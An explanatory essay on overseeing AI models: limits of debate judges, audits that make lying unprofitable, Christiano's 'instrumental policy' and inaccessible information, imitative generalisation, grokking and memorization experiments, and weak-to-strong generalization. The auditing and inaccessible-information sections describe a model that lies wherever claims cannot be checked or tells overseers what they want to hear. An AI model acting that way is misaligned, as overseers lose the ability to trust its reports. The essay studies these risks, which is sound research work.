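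The two possibilities are equally likely, and the difference between them has no connection with anything else the judge knows. Both debaters know what the supplier said. Alice always argues for Thursday and Bob for Friday, so one of them is lying, but which one depends on the world they are in. Suppose that if the promise was for Friday, Alice can still follow exactly the script she would have used if it had been for Thursday, and that Bob can do the same with his own script. The judge then has no way to distinguish the debates in the two worlds. If p is the probability that the judge decides on Thursday, p must be the same in both, and the judge's average accuracy is

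½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

A cleverer judge or a longer debate can change p, but p cancels out.

Even imperfect copying limits how accurate a judge can be. The total variation distance d measures how much the debates in the two worlds differ on average, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if no debate could occur in both. The best accuracy any judge can achieve is (1 + d)/2. If the liar imitates an honest debater well enough to bring d down to 0.1, no judge can be right more than 55% of the time.

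This is consistent with the debate theorems, because their judges can look up the disputed item. Irving and colleagues say that debaters may reveal evidence the judge hasn't seen, but that debate works only if debaters can't fake that evidence. They add that debating a coin flip is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin. They also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. In the supplier example, the best available result is probably that an honest debater wins by arguing that the judge has no way to find out which day it was.

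### What breaks the tie

A recording of the call would settle the matter, and it can be useful even if nobody plays it. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two debaters see a photograph that the judge can't see, and each may reveal one pixel. A debater who lies about the colour of a pixel loses as soon as the other reveals that pixel. The debaters can therefore make many claims about the photograph and rarely need to reveal a pixel.

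Related facts also help an overseer check a claim. In the same game, suppose Alice points out the green eye of a cat in the picture, and Bob, who has to claim that the picture shows a dog, says the green spot is a blade of grass. Grass would probably continue above or below the spot, so Bob also has to invent a reason why it doesn't. In the supplier's case, if the firm's delivery schedule pointed to the right day 80% of the time, a judge who simply followed it would be right that often. The multiplication table is easy to check because every entry is related to every other, and the facts in these examples are related in the same way, but more weakly.

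Sometimes the judge can wait for evidence. If the goods arrive on Thursday, that is evidence about the supplier's promise, although suppliers do break promises. Waiting doesn't help a manager who has to book the warehouse on Wednesday, but the overseer can still reward or penalize the model afterwards.

The overseer can also audit some claims and punish lies. Suppose a lie gains the model 1 point if it goes unnoticed and costs 49 points if the overseer catches it. If the overseer audits a random share a of the claims and an audit always exposes a lie, the average gain from lying is

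(1 − a) × 1 − a × 49 = 1 − 50a

Lying stops being worthwhile once the overseer audits more than 2% of claims, or 200 in 10,000. If an audit exposes a lie only half the time, the overseer has to audit more than 4%.

Unlike a simple spot check, this gives the model a reason to be truthful about the claims that nobody will check. But honest mistakes also lose 49 points. If the overseer audits 20% of claims and saying nothing scores zero, answering raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 90% sure. More seriously, the model mustn't be able to predict which claims are safe from an audit. Nobody can audit reports of unrecorded conversations, so a model that recognizes them can lie about all of them without losing points, however heavy the penalty for other lies.

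### Inaccessible information

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, has argued that ordinary training can push models towards truthfulness only where someone can check what they say. Flint, in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020), explains the argument with an imaginary world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it learns to predict the positions far ahead. They can reward correct predictions because they will see where the planets go.

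They would also like the model to explain why the planets move as they do. They don't know the laws of motion, so they can't compare the model's explanation with the right one. They can only reward explanations that are short and seem plausible, so training favours a model that gives whatever explanation seems plausible to them, whether or not it is true. Christiano calls this behaviour the instrumental policy. Inaccessible information is knowledge that the model uses but that training can't get it to report reliably. Christiano's examples include what Alice is thinking, as opposed to what she will say, and how much money someone really has, as opposed to the figure on their bank statement.

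Inaccessible information can be a short rule, such as the law of gravitation, or an arbitrary fact, such as what Alice was thinking last Tuesday. The law is easier to recover. Once someone has stated it, anyone can derive new predictions from it and test them, and an explanation that only sounds good will probably fail those tests. But if Alice's thought had no effect on anything she said or did, there is no way to test a report of it.

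*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) also relays Christiano's argument that the instrumental policy may be easier for a network to learn than honesty. "Give the answer that the overseer will like best" is one short rule that covers every question. To answer honestly about things nobody can check, the network may need extra machinery to translate its internal knowledge into words. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, so here compressibility would work against the overseer. The argument is informal and doesn't establish how often training produces such a policy.

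A reader of Flint's essay questioned the planetary example. Astronomers predicted the positions of planets long before Newton, so a network might also do so without having discovered anything like Newton's laws. It would then have no true explanation to give, and if asked for one, could only make one up.

Flint sees the problem as a fault in how people build AI. Developers define a huge range of possible models, score their behaviour and search for one that scores well. A chopstick factory does not make sticks of all shapes and send them to another building that returns only scores. Flint argues that developers need to look inside a model to know whether it is honest, and that they should rely more on design, as engineers do with aeroplanes and toothbrushes.

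Christiano replied in the comments that in AI, search currently does far better than design, though AI systems may become good designers. Another commenter pointed out that even a system whose designers understood every part of it would stop being transparent once it had read a book. This seems right, especially for arbitrary facts, because designers can't work out in advance what the book will contain.

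### Imitative generalisation

A month after describing the problem, Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, suggested a way to get at some of this knowledge, now known as imitative generalisation. Suppose researchers have more labelled photographs of dogs than anyone could look through, and they want to label a new set taken in different places. If every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, a network trained on them may learn to call any dog on snow a husky. Instead of relying on what the network learned, the researchers search for a text, z, that helps people label the photographs correctly. For dogs, z might be a guide to the breeds. The best z is the one that maximizes

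log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

- prior(z) is how probable people consider z before they have seen the labelled data.
- x is an example from the data, and y is its correct label.
- P(y | x, z) is the probability that people give to the correct label if they assume that z is true.
- Σ means that the second term is added up over all the labelled examples.

People can't make all these judgements themselves, so networks learn to imitate them. "Huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves" and "huskies are dogs on snow" may fit the old photographs equally well, but the search picks the first description because people find it much more plausible. Once the search has found the best description, z, people use it to label a sample of the new photographs, and another network learns to label the rest in the same way.

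The minimum description length principle minimizes this same sum with the signs reversed, with z as the rule. Using human judgement to determine the lengths is new, and it means that a rule people find natural counts as short.

### Why z grows with every arbitrary fact

Suppose the labelled data consist of questions about the telephone directory. If z doesn't include Ana's number, a reader assigns the right number a probability of 1/10,000, so each question about it lowers the log-likelihood by 13.3 bits. Adding the number to z removes that loss but also lowers the prior term by 13.3 bits, because before seeing the data people had no reason to expect this number over any other. If the data contain only one question about Ana's number, the two changes cancel, and each further question adds a net gain of 13.3 bits.

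The best z therefore contains the whole directory if all 10,000 people come up at least twice, but it needs only one line for a multiplication table, however many products the data contain.

The labelled data act as a source here. If z gave the wrong number for Ana, readers would answer the questions about her wrongly and z would score worse. Including a number that the data don't cover only makes z less probable, so the best z leaves it out. This is a strength of the method because it discourages plausible inventions, but it also means that z can't settle an arbitrary fact that the data don't cover.

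To compete with an ordinary network, z has to contain everything useful the network learned from the data. Christiano, in the comments on the proposal, expects z to be about as large as the network's parameters. At the storage rate that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1.2 million pages of plain text at 3,000 characters per page.

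### Objections and replies

Christiano argues that people could use z even though it is too long for anyone to read in full. Another model could produce any requested part of z, and two debaters could quote the few passages that matter for a given question. People could also use amplification, in which AI models answer the parts of a question and a person combines the answers. Looking up Ana's number in z would be no harder than finding it in a directory.

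Judging the plausibility of z as a whole looks much harder. If z contains 1,000 independent statements and people are 99% sure of each, the probability that all of them are true is only about 1 in 23,000. Such a low probability is acceptable because the method only compares one z with another, and the probabilities of independent statements can be multiplied. The difficulty comes from statements that are partly related. *Notes on Learning the Prior* discusses whether people could work out the probability of the whole by examining a few statements at a time, and uses the example of a four-sided die to show that this can fail.

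When a number from 1 to 4 is drawn at random, the statements "the result is 1 or 2", "the result is 1 or 3" and "the result is 1 or 4" are each true half the time. Any two are true together a quarter of the time, and all three are true together equally often. If "1 or 4" is replaced with "2 or 3", the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but the three statements can no longer all be true. A judge who looked only at pairs could not distinguish the consistent set from the impossible one. Larger versions of the example create the same problem for judges who look at more statements at once, although people might still be able to tell the sets apart if they understood which kinds of relation between statements cause the problem.

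Some commenters on Christiano's proposal doubted that it would keep knowledge readable to people. Charlie Steiner suggested that the network that imitates people might itself store facts about the data, where nobody could read them. Christiano replied that this network is rewarded for predicting what a person with z would say, so extra facts about the data wouldn't help it.

Daniel Kokotajlo raised a different worry. If a model answers N questions in training and 10N afterwards, and each answer has a 1/(10N) chance of being disastrous, the model has about a 10% chance of giving a disastrous answer during training but about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method only guarantees good answers on average and that rare failures need another remedy.

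Christiano has also become less confident that another model could produce a huge z on request, and now thinks z may have to resemble the network's own structure. Geoffrey Irving, another inventor of debate, also thinks z will probably end up being the network's weights. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the proposal may then become a form of interpretability research, which examines a trained network's internal workings to figure out what it knows.

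## Experiments on when networks find a rule and when they store examples

If z ends up being a network's weights, what people can learn from it depends on whether those weights hold a rule or a long list of examples. A network trained on half of a multiplication table could answer questions about that half by storing the entries or by learning the rule. Since 2022, researchers have trained small networks on tables like this to see when each happens.

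### A late jump in accuracy

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) used tables of modular arithmetic, which works like a clock. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 60 + 50 is 13. The network was trained on a random part of each table and had to fill in the rest. Each number was a separate symbol with no digits, so the network could learn how 60 relates to 61 only from the table entries containing them.

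In the best-known run, the operation was division and the training data contained half of the table. The network answered almost all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, or updates to its weights. On the other half of the table, it did hardly better than guessing until about step 100,000 and was not close to perfect until near step 1,000,000. Someone watching only the training accuracy would have seen almost no change after step 1,000.

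The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. Accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose more or less together when the networks had a larger share of the table, but with a smaller share they took much longer to reach 100% on unseen entries. For a table that combined reorderings of five objects, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50% when the networks had only 25–30% of the table. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other changes to training that Power and colleagues tried.

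The networks did not find the rule for some tables. The formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 fits on one line, but even networks trained on 95% of its table only memorized the entries they had seen. Power and colleagues comment that the data is effectively random to such a model. A short rule therefore helps only if the network's training can find it.

### Reading the rule from the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles. The same method on a smaller clock finds 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2:

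1. Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, about 51.4° apart. This puts 5 at an angle A of 257.1° and 4 at an angle B of 205.7°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.223 and −0.975 for A, and −0.901 and −0.434 for B.
2. Combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

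These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the position of 2. Each possible answer's score is the cosine of the angle between its position and 102.9°. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the others score less than zero. A second round places the numbers twice as far apart, so that they go around the circle twice. The answer 2 scores 1 again, but 1 and 3 now score −0.22. Adding the scores from both rounds gives 2 for the right answer and 0.40 for 1 and 3, the next highest.

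The last step matters more on a large clock. With 113 numbers and a single spacing, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. Nanda and colleagues' network used five spacings, and a wrong answer that scores well at one of them usually scores badly at another. Removing any of the five from the network's outputs made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them.

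Knowing the method also let Nanda and colleagues measure how much the network relied on it at each point in training. The network memorized the examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. It then built up the trigonometric method until about pass 9,400, while its performance on unseen sums hardly changed. Accuracy on those sums jumped only in the last stage, up to about pass 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the stored examples.

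Multiplication looked messier for several years, because the same analysis found no small set of spacings. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the networks had turned multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so adding the exponents gives 5 × 4 = 3⁹, which is 6. Researchers could see that the rule was compact only after they had listed the numbers by exponent instead of by size.

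### Why a rule can replace a table

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the jump by comparing the size of the weights each method needs to produce equally confident answers. They use "circuit" for the part of a network that carries out one method. Suppose one circuit has stored the training sums and another can add. Both give the right answers on the training data, and training strengthens both because larger weights make right answers more confident. Weight decay counteracts this by penalizing large weights. The more efficient circuit, which produces more confident answers with weights of the same size, gradually takes over.

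Each new example makes the table longer, so a storing circuit needs larger weights to remain equally confident. An adding circuit already gives the right answer to the new example, so its weights don't need to grow. Description length involves a similar trade-off. Writing down one answer modulo 113 takes about 6.8 bits, so if building a rule into a network took 6,800 bits, the rule would take fewer bits than any table of more than about 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues compared circuits by the size of their weights, not in bits, but they expected a similar crossing point, which they call the critical dataset size.

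To test this, they trained networks on examples with random labels, which no rule can predict, so the networks could only store the examples. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that used the trigonometric method did not.

They also predicted an effect nobody had reported, which they named "ungrokking". They trained a network on the whole table until it could add, then continued training it on a small part of the same table, which didn't contradict the rule. Accuracy on the other entries fell to nearly zero if the smaller set was below the critical size, and stayed high if it was above. As the theory predicted, the strength of the weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy.

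Near the critical dataset size, the two methods should be about equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on slightly more data than that, and at least six settled at a middling accuracy on unseen sums, one of them at 83%.

These predictions could easily have failed, so they are good evidence for the account, at least when training uses weight decay. But the network in Power and colleagues' division run grokked without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training favours small weights even without an explicit penalty. They leave open why the rule takes longer to learn than the table.

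Ungrokking matters for an overseer because developers often continue training a finished model on a much smaller dataset. A model that passed tests on unseen cases before this training may fail them afterwards, even if every example in the new dataset is correct.

### How much data speeds up the jump

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks in 384 configurations on modular addition and division. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 grokked, and for those the number of steps until they did so roughly followed

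T ∝ H^−0.27 × D^−2.04 × η^−0.50 × λ^−0.64

Here H is the width of the network, D is the share of the table in the training data, η is the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and λ is the strength of weight decay. Because the exponent of D is close to −2, 41% more data halves the time. Doubling the width divides the time by only about 1.2.

The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time, and it probably doesn't hold when data is scarce. Kataria used at least 30% of each table. Under the formula, removing one percentage point of the table just below that level should raise the time by less than 10%, whereas Power and colleagues measured a rise of 40–50% on their table of reorderings. The networks and tasks were different, but the gap is large. It fits the idea of a critical dataset size, since the time should rise steeply as the rule loses its advantage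 over the table.

### Is compression a cause or a consequence?

In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on modular arithmetic. They estimated the complexity of its weights by rounding them to four levels and checking how easily very short programs could generate the resulting patterns. The estimate dropped sharply as the network began to generalize, and afterwards they could skip a block of middle layers with almost no loss of accuracy. They argue that compression drives the jump in generalization, but because the two happened together, the drop in complexity could be the cause of the jump, its result or a result of something else.

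Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tried to separate these possibilities by measuring effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a grid of weights acts, with weak directions counting for less. A grid with 50 equally strong directions has an effective rank of 50. A grid with only two directions, one nine times as strong as the other, has an effective rank of about 1.4.

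Networks that found a rule compressed much more than networks that memorized their training data, as measured by the fall in effective rank. Among networks with one hidden layer, effective rank fell by 10.5% in those that grokked and by 1.1% in those fitted to random labels. Among transformers, it fell by 60% in those that grokked and by 15–23% in those that memorized the training data but didn't generalize within the training budget.

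The timing suggests that the fall in effective rank doesn't cause the jump in accuracy on unseen sums. All 29 transformers that grokked had memorized their training data within 250 steps, but they first reached 95% accuracy on unseen sums anywhere between step 6,500 and step 21,000. Effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after that, whether the transformer reached 95% early or late. In 28 of the 29, the fall began only after accuracy on unseen sums had passed 10%. In the simple networks, it always began after the jump.

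If low rank caused grokking, forcing a network to have low rank from the start should make it grok sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by replacing a weight matrix with the product of two thinner matrices. This replacement itself changes how fast a network learns, so they compared it with a product of two matrices that left the rank unrestricted. By the end of training, the transformers needed about 13 directions in one of their matrices. Networks limited to 32 directions in that matrix grokked at about step 14,350, compared with 14,100 without the limit. Tighter limits delayed grokking or made it less reliable. Limiting the matrix that represents the input numbers stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking at all.

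The comparison with unrestricted products was essential because, in the simple networks, splitting the grid made grokking seven to eight times faster even with no limit on rank. Anyone who had compared the limited networks only with ordinary ones would have credited the speed-up to low rank.

The 10.5% figure also depends on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. When Mehendale and Chopra continued the same runs with much smaller effective steps, the effective rank didn't fall.

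Low rank therefore looks like a consequence of grokking, but other kinds of compression may not be. A network can have small weights without low rank, and Mehendale and Chopra didn't test the pressure towards small weights that Varma and colleagues describe. That pressure remains a plausible cause of grokking, since stronger weight decay usually makes grokking faster. It probably isn't the only cause, because Mehendale and Chopra's simple networks grokked at almost the same time with and without weight decay.

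### How many bits fit in a parameter

Arbitrary facts follow no rule, so a network can only store them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many it can store, using biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, plus a place of work determined by the employer. A birth date chosen from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years takes about 16 bits. A whole biography takes 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

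They calculated how many bits it would take to write down all the facts and names, subtracted the uncertainty left in the trained model's predictions, and divided by the number of parameters. They didn't count the wording of the sentences. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training lost almost no capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

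Morris and colleagues measured the 3.6 bits per parameter cited earlier using strings of 64 random symbols, where each string contained 704 bits. They kept adding strings until the total amount the model stored stopped growing. Doubling the precision of the parameters raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The two measurements differ partly because they count different things. A model trained on biographies also has to learn how English sentences work and connect each date with the right person, however the sentence is worded. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) adds that the result depends strongly on how many times the model sees each item. This seems true of random strings too. One of Morris and colleagues' models stored about 3.6 million bits of most datasets, but only 2.0 million bits of the largest, which had 8 million strings. Given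 the length of training, it can have seen each of those strings only about 256 times.

Even the same kind of data can give very different figures. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports only 0.5–1 bits per parameter for unstructured sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which follows Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels, reports 0.78. Capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters in all these experiments, but the number of bits per parameter depends on the training.

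A random birthday without the year takes log2(365), or about 8.5 bits. At these rates, a model with a billion parameters could hold the following numbers of birthdays:

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 423 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 235 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 117 million |
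| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 | 92 million |
| *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* | 0.5–1 | 59–117 million |

These numbers are upper limits because they assume that the model stores only the birthdays, not even the names. If each name took another 20 bits, 2 bits per parameter would be enough for only about 70 million people. In principle, a model that always receives the name in the question can save most of those bits by storing only what it needs to produce the right date for each name in its training data. But such a model can't distinguish those names from new ones, so it would produce birthdays for new names too.

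Teaching a model facts also takes a lot of training text. Showing it 235 million birthdays 1,000 times each would require 235 billion statements. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of biographies with seven parts of useless text, models stored a twentieth as much about people whose biographies appeared 100 times as they did without the useless text. Marking the useful passages with a special symbol reduced the loss to a factor of two.

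A real model's error rate should therefore be higher than the singleton bound, because the model will probably fail to store many of the birthdays that appear only once among billions of other sentences.

Arbitrary facts don't compress, so how many a model knows is a clue to its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses that count to estimate the number of parameters in models whose developers don't publish it.

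### What unseen cases can tell an overseer

A network can score 100% on its training data whether it has learned a rule or stored a table, so training accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. Testing it on held-out cases, which the developers keep out of the training data, usually does. Someone who has only a stored table of results modulo 97 has a 1 in 97 chance of correctly guessing an unseen entry, and less than a 1 in 900,000 chance of correctly guessing three.

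A partly learned rule takes more test cases to expose. A network that is right about 83% of held-out sums, like the one Varma and colleagues found near the critical size, would get ten out of ten right about 16% of the time. It would get 25 out of 25 right less than 1% of the time.

The held-out cases also have to be ones the network can't answer from stored examples. Suppose a network has stored half of an addition table and ignores the order of the two numbers. If 37 + 48 isn't in its training data, there is an even chance that 48 + 37 is, so the network could answer about half of the held-out questions without being able to add. Power and colleagues found that networks tend to need less data to generalize on tables in which order doesn't matter, and they suggest this is partly because a transformer can easily ignore order.

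A held-out test can't show whether a model has learned arbitrary facts. If developers keep 1,000 people's birthdays out of the training data, the model should get about three of them right by chance, whether it has stored everyone else's birthday perfectly or learned nothing. To test it on birthdays it has seen, the overseer again needs a register.

An overseer can hold out the wording of a fact such as a birthday. If a model has seen the birthday in one sentence, a question phrased differently tests whether it stored the fact or only the sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li report that when a biography always appears in the same words, a model can recite it and still fail almost every question about it. They find that the model can answer such questions if the wording varies during training. Rephrasing the question is a useful test of memory, but it doesn't check whether the birthday is right.

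### From small tables to language models

Modular arithmetic has one exact rule, whereas ordinary text mixes many rules with many facts, as the Rules-and-Facts model does on a small scale. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter in language models too, but not to produce one sudden jump. Their explanation relies on a clear gap between two groups of circuits. A language model needs separate circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, which presumably develop at different speeds.

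The size of the network doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since Zhang and colleagues' network grokked with 48 layers and more than 1.5 billion parameters. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking outside arithmetic, with images, language and molecules. They also removed the delay from arithmetic tasks, which suggests that the delay depends on the training setup and that a network can find a rule without it.

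A bigger difference is how much spare capacity the networks had. Half of the division table modulo 97 has 4,656 entries, or about 31,000 bits. Power and colleagues' network had about 400,000 parameters, so even at 0.5 bits per parameter it could have stored those entries six times over. It found the rule even though it had room to store the examples. The models that Morris and colleagues trained on ordinary text generalized only once their capacity was full. Both groups call their result grokking, but the causes are probably different, and large language models are closer to Morris and colleagues' models.

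The comparison of seen and unseen cases does carry over. Morris and colleagues gave models the first half of a 64-token passage (a token is a word or part of one) and checked whether they could complete it exactly. When the training set was large enough and had no duplicates, the models completed passages from it barely more often than passages they had never seen. An overseer who looked only at the training passages would have taken these successes for memorization.

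Reading the rule from the weights hasn't carried over nearly as well. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to do it for one tiny network, and their measurements apply only to that network's task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, still described grokking as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated such measurements most completely.

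Facts are harder to study in real language models, because nobody knows exactly which ones were already in a model's training data. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, avoided this problem by having GPT-4o, an AI model, invent events and write news articles, blog posts and other documents about them. They then trained existing language models further on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. The models soon began to reproduce the documents word for word and also got better at answering questions about the events. Plain lists of the facts improved their answers least, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied wording helps.

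But some results suggested that the models may have been learning what the invented documents were generally like, not the individual facts in them. GPT-4o may have used certain kinds of names and plots more often than others, which would make a detail of one story easier to guess after reading the others. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted facts that a model could learn only from the documents, which requires that the invented facts follow no pattern.

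## Experiments on how errors and behaviours spread from training data

Falsehoods can follow a rule, as truths can. In the multiplication table with 50 misprints, each misprint takes about 27 bits to describe. But if every product in a table is too large by one, the rule "multiply and add one" reproduces all 10,000 errors and is hardly longer than "multiply". If networks favour short descriptions, they should learn these errors about as readily as the truth and have more trouble with scattered misprints.

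Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, such as solving equations and factoring expressions. Every problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so how often a solution appears doesn't indicate whether it is right. In one version of the data, each wrong solution contains a random error. In another, all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type follow one false rule.

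Krestnikov measures a model's preference for the right answer as

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

P is the probability the model assigns to a solution. The sum covers every wrong solution the error generator could have produced for that problem, an average of about 12 when errors are random. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

With 86 million parameters, the models gave the right answer a share of 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against a consistent false rule. The small gap between 48.8% and 50% probably arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. When Krestnikov kept only problems whose solutions had equal length, the share rose to 49.3%. The models therefore modestly preferred the truth to random errors but did not prefer it to a consistent false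 rule.

The preference didn't appear at every model size. Models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters scored below 50% even against random errors, partly because small models assign probability to wrong answers that never appeared in their training data. On a second set of problems, the preference appeared in models with at least 12 million parameters.

### Why comparing pairs overstates the effect

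The usual test compares the right answer with a single wrong one and counts how often the model gives the right one a higher probability. Suppose a model has learned that half the solutions in its data are wrong, but can't predict which of 12 possible errors a wrong solution will contain. It gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 4.2%. The right answer is 12 times as probable as any single wrong one, so the model passes every comparison, even though the wrong answers together are as probable as the right one.

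In Krestnikov's models with 86 million parameters, the right answer won 87.4% of such comparisons and had 77.6% of the two answers' combined probability. The share that counts all possible errors was only 59.0%. Measured by how far they exceed 50%, the pairwise figures therefore overstate the preference three- to fourfold.

Someone who sees only the model's top answer can still benefit when the wrong answers are split, because the correct answer can then rank first even if the wrong answers are more likely in total. After training on random errors, the largest of these models solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% after training on a consistent false rule. Part of this difference may come from the split rather than from any preference for the truth.

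### Predictability matters more than length

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that compression causes the preference, but later withdrew the claim. The main evidence was an experiment in which the data used one of several false rules, picked at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the success rate in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%, which seemed to show that models resist a falsehood when they have to store which rule applies to which problem. But the share barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The success rate rose because the second rule split the wrong answers.

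A second experiment varied the length of a single false rule. The rule multiplies a by b, then adds a number from a fixed list, chosen by the remainder when a is divided by the length of the list. For example, with a list of four numbers, 14 × 6 uses the entry for remainder 2. If that entry is 7, the false answer is 91 instead of 84. A longer list makes a longer rule, so if models resisted long falsehoods, the right answer's share should have risen with the length of the list. In the models with 86 million parameters, it was 55.6% with one number on the list and 51.3% with 64.

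The 55.6% is also an exception to the main result, because the models preferred the truth even though a list with one number is a perfectly consistent false rule. This rule corrupts only the first multiplication in a solution and leaves the remaining steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why that would matter.

A third experiment kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and changed how the training data chose among them. In some versions, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the choice, or the sum of two or three such digits did. These are the results for unseen problems in models with 474 million parameters:

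| What determines the wrong answer | Share of the right answer |
|---|---|
| A random draw | 54.9% |
| The sum of three last digits | 48.8% |
| The sum of two last digits | 49.2% |
| One last digit | 43.4% |
| One false rule, without a list | 49.9% |

The difference between the first and fourth rows holds in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. The easier it was to predict the wrong answer from the problem, the less the right answer stood out, although using two digits or three made no real difference.

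The 43.4% doesn't mean the models came to believe the false rule. Between the right answer and the rule's wrong answer, the right answer still had 65.1% of the probability. The models also gave probability to other wrong answers, so they may have been less sure of the arithmetic. A wrong answer that depends on one digit is easier to predict and takes fewer bits to store than a random one, so compression could still be the explanation, but these experiments don't measure it.

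Krestnikov also altered the names in paragraphs from Wikipedia. In the consistent version, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models with up to 86 million parameters preferred the true paragraph in only 45.9–48.7% of pairs, so they didn't filter out consistent falsehoods in ordinary prose either. When each name was replaced by a random one, they preferred the true paragraph in about 70% of pairs. This isn't evidence of a preference for truth, because a typical paragraph contained eight replaced names and hardly any model could have guessed the altered version.

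Models prefer consistent falsehoods more often when the falsehoods are more common in the training data. When 60% of the mathematical solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. But with four random errors for every correct solution, the right answer still had a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% it would have had if the models had copied the frequencies in the data.

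### Students of a flawed supervisor

An overseer who trains a model also puts errors into its data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by letting a small model stand in for the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the strong one recovered:

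recovered gap = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much earlier model. Students did considerably worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

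A student can do better than its teacher if the teacher's mistakes have no pattern. Suppose a teacher gives the wrong label to 20% of true-or-false science questions. If the mistakes are random, the right label is still the more common one for every kind of question, so a student that learns what the questions have in common will learn the right answers. But if the teacher always gets the longest 20% wrong, a student can fit the labels perfectly by giving the right answer to every other question and the wrong answer to those.

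Burns and colleagues tested both cases with simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal representation of science questions. In the predictable case, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could copy its mistakes exactly. The student copied most of them and ended up hardly better than the supervisor. In the unpredictable case, Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's had been. The student became much more accurate than its labels. When they combined the two kinds of error, the student averaged out the random errors but kept the predictable ones, so it recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the random errors were added.

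They found the same thing when they fine-tuned whole language models, which means continuing their training on a small dataset. Labels with identical error rates produced very different students, depending on which labels were wrong. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, the student quickly learned the errors. When the labels came from a real weak model, the student often improved at first and then began to copy that model's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels, which the overseer doesn't have.

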